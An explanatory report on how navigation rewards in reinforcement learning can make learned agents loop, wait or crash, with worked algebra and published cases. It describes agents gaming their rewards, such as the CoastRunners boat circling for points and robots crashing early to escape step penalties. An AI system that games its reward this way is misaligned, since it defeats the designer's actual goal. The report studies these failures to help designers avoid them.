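# Looping, short-sighted and risky behaviour in learned navigation under terminal rewards and collision penalties

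## Navigation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The engineer who sets up the training decides what earns reward. Roboticists use the method to teach wheeled robots, robot arms and simulated cars to reach a target without hitting anything. Most of the training happens in simulation, because letting a real robot learn by crashing is expensive.

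The obvious reward for a navigation task gives a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for a collision. Under such rewards, agents sometimes learn to drive in circles or stand still until time runs out. Others drive through gaps that a careful driver would avoid, or steer into a wall because crashing ends a steady loss of reward. Some of this behaviour is a failure to learn, but some of it earns the highest reward available, and more training makes agents do it more reliably.

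### One robot, one room

Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a spot by the far wall, with a table in the way. Time runs in short steps. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's position and speed and the positions of the table and the goal. A real robot never has all of this information. *RUMOR* (Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano, 2024) describes a planner for two-wheeled robots among moving obstacles, whose positions and speeds the software has to estimate from a laser scanner. Other researchers use "state" to mean whatever the robot senses. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), the state consists of the laser readings, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's current speeds.

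An *action* is what the robot does in one step. In RUMOR, an action is a forward speed and a turning speed. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for indoor robots that steer by camera, allows only four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 30 degrees, or stop. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The rule may be partly random, and training changes it.

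An *episode* is one attempt at the crossing. It can end when the robot reaches the goal, hits the table, or runs out of steps. Reaching the goal leads to a *terminal state*, after which no further reward can arrive. A collision does too if the designer has decided that collisions end the episode, which is common but optional. A *timeout* is different because the robot may be in an ordinary state in the middle of the room when the steps run out. In RUMOR, this happens after 500 steps of 0.2 seconds. The reward specification in *LCLA* (2026), a system that navigates by verbal instructions, makes the distinction explicit by counting a timeout as cutting the episode short only if the robot has neither succeeded nor collided.

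The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and most designers shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

RUMOR sets γ to 0.99. A 6 m crossing at the robot's top speed of 0.7 m/s takes about 43 steps, so at the start the reward for arriving is discounted to roughly 65% of its full value. The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) sets γ to 0.9 for a robot moving through a crowd, but its exponent counts metres of travel at the robot's preferred speed, not steps. On that scale RUMOR's γ is about 0.93 per metre, so the two discount rates are closer than the original values of γ suggest.

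Sensors are noisy and people move unpredictably, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims for the highest *expected* return, the average over many episodes.

### The standard reward

The lecture slides for Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advise that a goal should specify what the agent is to achieve and not how. The simplest navigation reward that follows the advice has three numbers in it. The robot receives G on the step that reaches the goal, loses C on a step with a collision, and loses a small c on every step as an incentive not to dawdle. Everything else earns zero. (Some authors write G for the return; here it is only the reward for arriving.)

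Without discounting, a robot that reaches the goal after T steps has a return of G − cT. One that crashes at step T, ending the episode, has a return of −C − cT, and one that stands still until a timeout at step N has a return of −cN.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names goal, collision and time as the three main components of rewards in the literature, with varying weights. RUMOR's reward is a fair example, although it has no time penalty. The robot receives 15 for reaching the goal and −15 for a collision. On other steps it receives 2.5 per metre of progress towards the goal, minus a small penalty if it is within 0.2 m of an obstacle. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a reward closer to the full standard form for a robot in dense crowds: 10 for the goal,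 −20 for a collision and −0.025 on every step, with a reward for progress (4 per metre) and a penalty for closeness.

Rewards for progress are a form of *reward shaping*, extra reward that guides learning on top of the reward that defines the task. They are very common because a robot that moves at random may never reach the goal and so may never receive G.

Other published rewards look quite different. Chen and colleagues took theirs from earlier work. It gives 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a penalty for closeness, and zero for an uneventful step. Zhou, Piao and colleagues used the same numbers seven years later in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025). *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation* (2023) gives 200 for the goal and subtracts 200 for a collision and 2 for each step, while *From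 Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) gives 2000 for the goal and subtracts 200 for a collision.

| Work | G | C | c per step | C ÷ G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 10 | 20 | 0.025 | 2 |
| Martinez-Baselga and colleagues | 15 | 15 | none | 1 |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation* | 200 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | 1 | 0.25 | none | 0.25 |
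| Lee and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| *From Seeing to Experiencing* | 2000 | 200 | none listed | 0.1 |

The absolute sizes of the rewards matter less than their ratios, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every return by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the table, these ratios span a factor of twenty. The 200-point penalty in the last row is one of the two mildest relative to the goal reward. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) goes further, giving its mobile robot 10 for reaching the goal and no separate lump-sum penalty for a collision or a timeout.

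### Loops, short sight and risk

A *loop* is a stretch of behaviour that begins and ends in the same state, such as circling a pillar, spinning on the spot or standing still. In a crowd the full state never quite repeats because the people have moved, so in practice a loop means that the robot returns to the same position and heading. Zhou and colleagues attribute most timeouts in crowd navigation to the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot surrounded by people it cannot predict finds no path that looks safe and stays put. A loop is not always a mistake, since staying put for a few seconds may be the right thing to do.

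*Short-sighted* behaviour gives too little weight to later consequences. For example, the robot drives straight at the goal and into a dead end because the first metres look good. Chen and colleagues use the word for older planners that react to the crowd by looking one step ahead. A learned policy can be short-sighted without that built-in limit, for instance because its discount factor gives the distant goal nearly zero value. "Myopic" also describes training schemes that deliberately reward only the immediate step, which are a separate subject.

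In economics, a *risk-seeking* agent prefers a gamble to a sure payment of the same average value. An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral about reward, so a certain 5 is worth the same to it as an even chance of 10 or nothing. In navigation, it is more useful to call a policy risk-seeking if it accepts more collision risk than the people concerned would. A risk-neutral agent can easily have such a policy if the collision penalty is small.

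Chen and colleagues give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.25 for a collision, both discounted here by a factor of 0.9 per metre. Consider a robot that can take a 4 m route through a group of people, with a 10% chance of hitting someone halfway, or a 7 m route around them with no risk. The longer route is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The shorter route is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁴ − 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.9², or about 0.57. Ignoring the small penalty for passing close to people, the best policy is therefore to accept a 10% chance of hitting someone to save three metres.

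The definition depends on knowing what risk people accept, which can be estimated at least roughly for driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates, for nine published driving rewards, the crash rate at which driving becomes worth no more than leaving the car parked, and compares those rates with estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashes 2000 times as often as the estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score at least as well as staying parked. The human figures are crude and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but a gap this large would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

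### Faulty reward or failed learning

A trained robot may misbehave because the reward is faulty, so that the bad behaviour is the best policy under it, or because the reward is acceptable but learning failed to find the good policy. Longer training or better exploration can correct a failure of learning, but will entrench the bad behaviour if the reward is faulty.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. If the only obstacle term is a penalty for collision, a path that clears a pillar by five centimetres earns no more than one that barely clears it, and it usually takes longer. If the reward also penalises time, the best policy passes as close to the pillar as it can without touching it. The trained arm came close to this, with a minimum clearance of 9.6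 mm. When Hao added a penalty for being near a pillar, the clearance grew to 47.9 mm. The small clearance therefore came from the reward rather than from poor learning.

The other candidate comes from Hao's preliminary runs, in which a collision ended the episode. Training collapsed to policies that collided every time, which Hao attributes to a failure to learn. That is probably right, but it assumes that a policy that reached the goal would have scored higher. This isn't self-evident, because the reward also subtracts the arm's distance from the goal at every step, and an early crash ends those deductions.

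One can check that presumption by adding up the rewards along the bad trajectory and the desired one, using the discount factor and termination rules used in training, and comparing the totals. If the bad trajectory scores as high or higher, the reward is at fault. If the desired one scores higher, and the robot was physically able to produce it with the sensors it had, the learning is suspect.

Knox and colleagues ran a version of this check without training anything. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The crashing car earned more under seven of the nine rewards, although presumably everyone would prefer the parked one.

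RUMOR's reward correctly ranks staying put above crashing on a 6 m trip. Ignoring discounting, arriving earns about 30 (15 for progress and 15 for the goal), staying put earns 0, and crashing halfway earns 7.5 − 15 = −7.5. On longer trips, crashing can score higher than staying put. A robot that covers nearly all of a 10 m trip and then hits something beside the goal collects almost 25 for progress, so it ends with about +10, and discounting at 0.99 barely changes that figure. This hardly matters for a policy that can arrive, since arriving would earn about 40, but it does matter where the last stretch is blocked or too crowded to cross safely, because the choice there is between waiting and crashing.

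For risky behaviour, the check must compare average scores rather than single trajectories, because a reckless dash that happens to succeed scores at least as well as a careful crossing. The break-even collision risk, p*, is the collision probability at which an attempt has the same average score as never finishing. One favourable comparison also does not show that a reward is sound, since some other bad trajectory may outscore both of those compared.

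Outsiders also often lack the information to do the calculations. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully stated its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length. The team had to write to the authors for the missing details. Eight of the ten papers used shaped rewards, and only three of those eight reported the returns of their trained policies. Most compared policies by other measures, such as how often the car crashed, but a high crash rate alone is consistent with either explanation.

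## When finishing, waiting or crashing earns the most reward

Under the standard reward, a robot has three broad options: attempt the trip and risk a collision, loop forever, or crash at once. Which earns the most depends on G, C, c, γ and the chance of a collision, and simple algebra is enough to compare them.

### The break-even collision risk

Suppose an attempt takes n steps, with a penalty of c per step. The episode then ends, either at the goal with probability 1 − p or in a collision with probability p. The agent can instead loop with no time limit, receiving the same penalty per step.

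With discounting, the loop's step penalties are c, γc, γ²c and so on, which add up to K = c/(1 − γ). Looping forever is therefore worth −K. If c is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, K is 1.

The costs of an attempt follow the same series but stop after n steps, when they have reached K(1 − γⁿ). The final reward arrives after those n steps, so discounting shrinks it by γⁿ:

attempting = −K(1 − γⁿ) + γⁿ[(1 − p)G − pC]

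Subtracting the value of looping, −K, gives

attempting − looping = γⁿ[(1 − p)G − pC + K]

Since γⁿ is positive, attempting is better whenever the bracket is positive, which means whenever p is below

p* = (G + K)/(G + C)

The length of the trip has dropped out. For the first n steps the two options cost exactly the same, so those steps cannot favour either. After that, the attempt yields G or −C while the loop still has costs of K to come, and discounting shrinks all three by the same γⁿ. A longer trip therefore narrows the gap between the options without changing which is better. (If the last step also costs c and the final reward arrives on that step, γK replaces K in the formula. At γ = 0.99 this hardly matters.)

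With a goal reward of 1, a collision penalty of 9 and no step penalty, p* is 1/10, so the robot should set out if its collision risk is below 10% and stay put otherwise. Adding a step penalty of 0.01 doubles p* to 2/10, because the robot now loses reward by staying put. The designer may have added the step penalty only to discourage dawdling, but it also makes a higher collision risk worth taking.

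| c | γ | K | p* (G = 1, C = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any below 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 10 | 1.10 |

The discount factor matters as much as the step cost. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 pushes p* above 1 here, so even an attempt that is certain to end in a collision earns a higher return than looping. Many engineers would see this change as a technical adjustment to help the robot plan further ahead.

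Knox and colleagues used a more general version of this calculation to get the crash rates for driving rewards mentioned earlier. They calculated the crash probability at which a gamble between a successful trip and a crash has the same expected return as staying put. In their example, a crash is worth −10, staying put −5 and success 10, so the two returns are equal when one trip in four succeeds, or p* = 0.75. (Their p is the probability of success, while p here is the probability of a crash.) This version works for any reward, including a shaped one, as long as the three returns can be calculated.

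*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one of the papers in their survey, uses a reward with almost exactly the standard form. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, with γ at 0.99. K is again 1, so p* is 2/11, or about 18%. A car that collided on one crossing in six would still outscore a car that never pulled out. Yet of the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues compared a parked car with one that crashes halfway, this is one of only two under which the parked car scores higher. The 18% figure assumes that the car could wait indefinitely. A time limit would reduce the total penalty for waiting and lower p* somewhat.

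### Crashing to escape the step cost

If a collision ends the episode, it also ends the step penalties. Looping forever incurs a penalty of K and an immediate crash incurs roughly C, so crashing is better than looping whenever K is larger than C. Crashing early is also better than crashing late, since every step before the crash adds a penalty.

For crashing to be the best policy overall, it must beat the trip to the goal as well. Keep G at 1, c at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, but lower the collision penalty to 0.5. A robot that takes one step and then crashes has a return of −0.01 − 0.99 × 0.5 = −0.505. A trip with no collision risk at all has a return of 2γⁿ − 1:

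| Length of a perfectly safe trip | Return |
|---|---|
| 50 steps | 0.21 |
| 100 steps | −0.27 |
| 138 steps | −0.500 |
| 139 steps | −0.505 (just below the crash) |
| 200 steps | −0.73 |

Crashing on the first step earns more reward than completing a trip of 139 or more steps with no collision risk. The robot in RUMOR takes 0.2-second steps and has a top speed of 0.7 m/s, so 139 steps would take it about 28 seconds and cover about 19 metres at full speed, which is not unusual for a corridor. If the trip has a 20% collision risk, crashing is the best policy from 123 steps.

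Trip length matters in this comparison because the crash comes at the start and avoids the cost of the remaining steps. In general, an immediate crash beats a safe trip when

γⁿ⁻¹ < (K − C)/(G + K)

If C is at least K, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the condition can never hold. A collision penalty of at least c/(1 − γ) therefore rules out deliberate crashing, at least when only the goal or a collision ends the episode. But if the risk of the trip is above p*, the best policy is now to wait rather than head for the goal. If collisions do not end the episode, a crash saves nothing, so this reason to crash disappears.

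Under the reward in the table, the best policy drives to the goal when it starts 100 steps away and crashes when it starts 150 steps away. This suggests that if a trained robot is deliberately crashing to avoid further step penalties, its collisions should cluster right at the start of the route and become common quite suddenly beyond a certain starting distance. A robot that navigates poorly also collides more often on longer trips, but its collisions should happen all along the route.

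*Multi-agent navigation based on deep reinforcement learning and traditional pathfinding algorithm* (2020) addresses part of the problem by requiring that the time penalties on the longest permitted path add up to no more than the goal reward. The paper uses rewards of 1 for arriving, −0.5 for colliding and −0.0001 per step, so paths can be up to 10,000 steps long. Any arrival within that limit has a total reward of at least zero, while a collision brings a penalty of 0.5, so an agent that can reach its target safely never gains by crashing.

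That protection doesn't apply to an agent whose way is blocked. If the limit really were 10,000 steps and a timeout carried no extra penalty, waiting for the timeout would incur a total undiscounted penalty of 1, twice that of a collision. With γ at 0.99, crashing is no longer the better option, because K is then only 0.01. Whether the reward favours crashing therefore depends on a discount factor that the rule doesn't specify.

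*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a more general version of the result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its existence. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. This is because the agent receives no reward after its existence ends, so ending it has a value of zero, which is less than the value of a future of positive rewards and more than that of a future of negative ones.

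In their setting, moving the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns an agent that preserves itself into one that seeks its own end. This is surprising at first, because subtracting the same amount from every reward usually leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But that holds only if every policy collects the same number of rewards. Navigation episodes vary in length, so subtracting 0.01 at each step penalises long episodes more than short ones. (Multiplying all rewards by ten is still harmless.)

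The theorems include nothing like the collision penalty. With a penalty of C, the robot should crash only if every alternative is worth less than −C, rather than less than zero. Martin and colleagues also warn that their agents are incomputable and that real agents may behave differently. For a navigation robot, however, the calculations above can be done directly, and they lead to the same conclusion.

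### When every step pays

Suppose now that the robot earns a small positive reward b on every step, with no step cost. Looping for ever is then worth b/(1 − γ), and the same subtraction as before gives

attempting − looping = γⁿ[(1 − p)G − pC − b/(1 − γ)]

If b/(1 − γ) is larger than G, this is negative even when p is zero, so the robot should never finish, however safe the trip. With G at 1 and γ at 0.99, any b above 0.01 is enough. The trip length cancels again, so even a robot right next to the goal should turn away. Arriving would earn G once and end a stream of rewards worth more than G.

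Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, gives a textbook example with nine squares and a discount factor γ of 0.99. One square is an exit with a reward of 10, another gives a reward of r on every visit, and the rest give −1 per visit. When r is 0, the best policy passes through that square on the way to the exit, but when r is 3, the best policy is to stay there indefinitely. Collecting 3 per step forever has a discounted value of 300, and although the agent sometimes slips out of the square, this loses far too little reward to make the exit a better choice.

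Many designers reward a robot for moving, which can unintentionally reward it for taking longer. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car-like robot escaping tight dead ends. It receives 500 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a minor collision or 500 for a crash. On every step, it also earns a bonus equal to its driving speed plus its turning speed, meant to stop it from freezing, and a further amount for moving toward the exit.

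According to the paper, the collision penalty is far larger than any gain from these smaller terms. That is plausible for a single step, but the gains accumulate over many steps. A robot that drives back and forth keeps earning the reward for speed, while its gains and losses for direction roughly cancel. Suppose that this earns it 2 per step. Driving back and forth forever then adds up to 200 when γ is 0.99, and the best policy still heads for the goal, but it adds up to 2000 when γ is 0.999, and the best policy stays in the dead end. Whether a real robot could earn that much depends on its speed and the time limit, so this example is a reason to calculate the total, not evidence that the reward failed.

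*Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* uses a reward, listed by Knox and colleagues, that gives nothing for reaching the goal. A car driving at 5 m/s earns 5 points per step of a tenth of a second, minus 0.1 to encourage it to reach the goal quickly. Arriving ends the episode, so the reward favours driving on over arriving. A collision subtracts 10 points, about what the car earns in two steps. In practice this probably does limited harm, because the episode also ends if the car strays more than two metres from its route. The car therefore has little room to cover extra distance, and driving more slowly would earn it about the same for a given stretch of road.

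### A grid world with two exits

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, presents a grid world small enough to solve exactly. The grid is four squares wide and three high, with coordinates (column, row) counted from the bottom left. The agent starts at (1,1), and a wall fills (2,2). The exit at (4,3), in the top right corner, is worth +1. The exit directly below it, at (4,2), is worth −1 and represents a collision. This report calls it the pit.

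The agent can move up, down, left or right. It goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. An agent that blindly goes up twice and then right three times, a shortest route to the good exit, gets there only about 33% of the time. A policy therefore has to specify a move for every square the agent might reach.

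All the other squares have the same reward, and there is no discounting, so the average total reward for any fixed policy is its average exit reward plus the per-step reward times its average number of steps. A graph of this total against the per-step reward is a straight line, as noted in a hint in the exercises for *Making Complex Decisions*. The best policy is the one with the highest line, so it stays the same over a range of per-step rewards and then changes abruptly where two lines cross.

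The table shows the best moves in the three squares where the pit matters most, using the ranges printed in the chapter.

| Reward per step | At (3,1), one square from the pit diagonally | At (3,2), to the left of the pit | At (4,1), below the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | right | right, into the pit | up, into the pit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | up, the short route | up | left |
| −0.04 | left, the long route | up | left |
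| −0.0221 to 0 | left, the long route | left, into the wall | down, into the wall |
| above 0 | any move | left, into the wall | down, into the wall |

When the reward per step is below −1.6284, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the pit. From the start, the pit is four moves away and the good exit is five, so the best policy sets off towards the pit, crashing deliberately to avoid further step penalties.

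From (3,2), going up towards the good exit takes about 0.93 more steps on average than moving into the pit, and it raises the average exit reward by about 1.53. Once the penalty per step exceeds about 1.65, the extra penalty outweighs that gain, and moving into the pit becomes the better choice. Solving the equations exactly puts this boundary at −1.6497 rather than the printed −1.6284, and the start of the next range at −0.4526 rather than −0.4278.

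These small corrections explain a discrepancy in teaching material. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the printed boundary but shows the agent in the square beside the pit heading for the good exit. That move is right when the step reward is just above −1.6497, but not when it is below that value.

When the reward per step is between −0.4278 and −0.0850, the penalty is small enough for the agent to keep going until it reaches the good exit, but still too large for it to take a detour. At (3,1) it takes the short route up past the pit, though this only matters if it has slipped onto the bottom row. As Gao explains, two routes from the start are equally short, and the agent takes the one along the left side and the top because it is less exposed to the pit.

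With a reward of −0.04 per step, the agent at (3,1) now goes back and round the wall. The long route takes 8.4 steps on average and ends in the pit 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.1 steps and 12% for the short route. Its average exit reward is 0.19 higher, so the extra 4.3 steps are worthwhile as long as the penalty per step is less than about 0.045.

At a step penalty of 0.04, the long route is only slightly better, and at 0.05 the short route past the pit would be better. Hahsler, in *MDP*, solved the 0.04 case numerically and got values of 0.651 for going left at (3,1) and 0.633 for going up. A designer who watched the agent take the detour might conclude too readily that the reward makes it cautious.

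Hahsler also simulated a policy with randomly chosen moves, which never reached either exit in 1000 episodes. Each episode stopped after 100 moves with a total reward of −4, far worse than falling into the pit straight away.

When the reward per step is **between −0.0221 and 0**, each step loses so little reward that the agent takes no risk at all. At (4,1), moving left would carry a 10% chance of slipping up into the pit, so the agent pushes down against the outer wall instead. Each push leaves it in place 90% of the time and slides it left to safety 10% of the time, so getting away takes ten moves on average. This is the best policy, although the agent would look stuck to an observer. At (3,2), the agent likewise pushes against the inner wall until it slips up or down.

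**When the per-step reward is above 0** and there is no discounting, staying forever earns an infinite total, so the agent avoids both exits. Its choice of move matters only in the squares next to them, including (3,3), where it moves left to avoid the good exit. With discounting, a slightly positive reward would not be enough to keep the agent from the good exit. At γ = 0.99, the per-step reward would have to reach roughly 0.01, in line with the condition b/(1 − γ) > G.

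The lack of discounting also explains why waiting for ever is never the best policy when each step is penalised. K is then infinite, so any exit is better than none, and the only choices are which exit to take and by which route.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula for p* applies when all the danger is at the end of the trip. If the robot instead has to get through a busy doorway 50 steps before the goal, the collision penalty comes sooner than the goal reward, so discounting shrinks it less. With G at 1, C at 9, γ at 0.99 and no step cost, the break-even risk at the doorway falls from 10% to about 6%. This risk now depends on the distance from the doorway to the goal, but still not on the distance to the doorway. Real robots can also set out, find the doorway blocked and wait there, though this calculation compares only going with not going.

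The formula also assumes that there is only one route. It can be used to check whether a route is better than staying put, but not to choose between two routes whose risks are both below p*. In that choice the routes' lengths no longer cancel, as the choice at (3,1) shows, so a short risky route can beat a long safe one.

The most serious omission is that p depends on how well the robot drives. With G = 1 and C = 9 again, and no step cost or discounting, a beginner that collides on 40% of its attempts averages 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 per attempt, while standing still earns 0. If practice brought its collision rate down to 2%, it would average 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8. But if the robot learns to wait early in training, while driving still earns less on average, it stops getting the practice that would have made driving the better policy.

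Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that, with a large collision penalty, training may settle on not moving because the current policy is in fact too dangerous. They reply that the reward should describe the task rather than the robot's present ability. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or beginning with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

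So the p to compare with p* is the collision risk of the best driving the robot could learn, not its risk halfway through training. If even the best driving has a risk above p*, standing still is the best policy and the reward has to change. If that risk is below p*, a robot that stands still has failed to learn. But nobody knows the lowest achievable risk in advance, and a robot that has stopped moving provides no new data about it.

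## Why trained agents return to the same state

A robot may circle a pillar until the timeout because the loop earns reward, because leaving it risks a collision, or because the policy contains no way out. These causes look much the same on video but need different fixes, and the logged rewards help distinguish them.

### Loops that earn reward

Suppose a loop takes L steps, and the rewards along it, discounted back to its first step, add up to S. The second lap earns the same S but starts L steps later, so discounting shrinks it by γᴸ. The third lap shrinks by γ²ᴸ, and so on:

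S + γᴸS + γ²ᴸS + … = S/(1 − γᴸ)

If the only reward is a step cost c, the formula gives −c/(1 − γ), which is the −K of the previous section. If S is positive, the formula gives an upper bound on the loop's value, because a timeout cuts off the later laps.

For example, a robot might move one metre per step, earn 0.1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal, lose nothing for retreating and receive 1 for arriving. Moving forward a metre and back is a loop with L = 2 and S = 0.1. With γ = 0.99, repeating it forever gives a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 5. A limit of 100 steps lowers this to about 3.2, still well above the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

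The best policy here is to drive towards the goal, stop a metre short and shuttle back and forth there. Shuttling at the start would earn less, because every metre forward earns 0.1 but only half the steps of the loop do. From a metre short, entering the goal earns 1.1 and the loop is worth 4.97. An observer would see the robot navigate competently and then turn back just before the goal. At γ = 0.95 the loop is worth only 0.97 from the same spot, so the robot enters the goal.

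Penalising retreat removes most of the incentive to loop. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a benchmark navigation task, the reward subtracts as much for a metre of retreat as it adds for a metre of progress. Under that rule, each lap of the example loop yields 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001, and repeating it forever yields a discounted total of 0.05.

The classic example of a missing penalty comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), an article in Danish, describes the balancing stage. The agent controlled the torque on the handlebars and could shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

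In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle went round the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It got closer to the goal during half of each lap, so the agent earned reward on that half and received no penalty on the other. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward function rewarded this behaviour, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

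Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100. Each step has a reward of −1, and a step toward the goal earns an extra 3, so one step forward and one back earn a net 1. Without discounting, the loop's total grows without limit and eventually exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the endless loop is worth about 51 and the best policy goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 500 and the best policy is to keep looping.

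OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes another famous case, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for finishing the course. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

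In OpenAI's account, circling scored higher than any normal completion of the course could, so finishing was not the best policy. Google DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. However, OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the lagoon was the best place to circle, and the points were the game's own score, not a supplement to a reward for finishing.

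### Loops that avoid collisions

The boat crashed constantly, so caution can't explain its circling. It does seem to explain the behaviour of an indoor robot that Morad, Mecca and colleagues (2020) describe in *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments*. The agent has to find a named object, such as a football, in rooms that it sees only through a camera. An episode ends when it reaches the object, hits something or runs out of time. The reward on each step is

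r = [target reached] + δ([new place] − [collision]) + 0.01d

Each term in square brackets equals 1 if its event happens on that step and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance travelled. The team set δ to 0.25 and d to 0.2, so the agent receives 1 for finding the target, −0.25 for a collision, 0.25 for reaching a new place and 0.002 for an ordinary step forward.

Without the reward for new places, the agent settled into spinning on the spot to avoid the collision penalty, and this behaviour was difficult to escape. Morad and colleagues call it a local maximum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the return, although a very different policy would earn a higher one. They report the behaviour in one sentence, without numbers, so it isn't clear how often it happened.

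The reward values fit that description. Spinning earns 0. Without the exploration reward, an agent has to take 125 steps forward before the distance reward makes up for one collision. A beginner is likely to hit something well before then, so it does better by spinning. A competent agent does better by heading for the target, because with G = 1 and C = 0.25 the break-even collision risk p* is 80%. Even a robot that crashed on three trips out of four and found the target on the fourth would outscore one that spun. By the test used earlier for faulty rewards, the spinning was a failure of learning.

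With the exploration reward, an agent early in training can make up for one collision by reaching one new place. It can't collect the reward by circling, because the software records the positions visited in the episode and gives the reward only at some distance from all of them.

However, rewarding new places can also draw the agent away from the target. Visiting four new places earns as much as reaching the target, and reaching the target ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, a ten-step detour to one more new place adds about 0.24, while delaying the target reward loses less than 0.10. If the detour carries little risk of collision, an agent that can already see the football would earn more reward by exploring the rest of the building first. These detours are limited because the building has a finite number of new places.

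Morad and colleagues also trained the winning system from a 2019 navigation challenge with a collision penalty and episodes that ended on collision. It did not learn an effective policy. They attribute this to rewards becoming rarer. Caution is a different explanation, but the two can easily occur together. Their main remedy was to choose training trips by estimated difficulty, with plenty of easy ones early on. This should also reduce spinning, because on short, clear trips even an agent early in training may arrive often enough to make setting out worthwhile.

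### Loops that come from not knowing the way

A robot can also loop when looping neither earns reward nor avoids a penalty. Suppose its policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it always chooses the same action for the same observation. Suppose also that nothing else in the room moves and that each action always has the same effect in a given state. If the robot returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the actions that brought it back there, and so loop forever.

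If the room has n possible states, a robot still moving after n steps must have been in one of them twice. So the robot either finishes or crashes within n steps, or it loops until the timeout, and a longer time limit won't help.

Training cannot remove some of these loops. For example, a robot might have to reach the middle square of a corridor five squares long, sensing only whether there is a wall immediately to its left or right. It can recognise the two ends, where it should move inwards, but the squares on either side of the goal look identical. A deterministic policy without memory must go right in both or left in both. If it goes right, the robot reaches the goal from the left half of the corridor, but in the right half it moves back and forth between the last two squares forever.

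A policy that chooses left or right at random in the look-alike squares always reaches the goal eventually, in three steps on average. A robot with memory can reduce the average to two steps by going right first and, if it meets the end wall, turning back and continuing left. This takes one step from the left-hand square and three from the right-hand one.

How quickly random actions get a robot out of a loop depends on the loop. If each lap has a probability q of ending in escape, the robot needs 1/q laps on average. If the loop is ten steps long and the robot picks a random action on 5% of its steps, it takes at least one random action on about 40% of laps, but many of these actions lead straight back into the loop. If one random action in five gets it out, it escapes on about 10% of laps, so it circles for roughly 100 steps. Random actions can also steer it into an obstacle.

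Engineers often let a robot choose actions with some randomness during training, then remove the randomness in deployment to make its behaviour steadier. Loops that the randomness used to break can then appear for the first time. Passers-by can also break loops by changing what the robot observes, so a policy that works in a busy building may get stuck there when it is empty at night.

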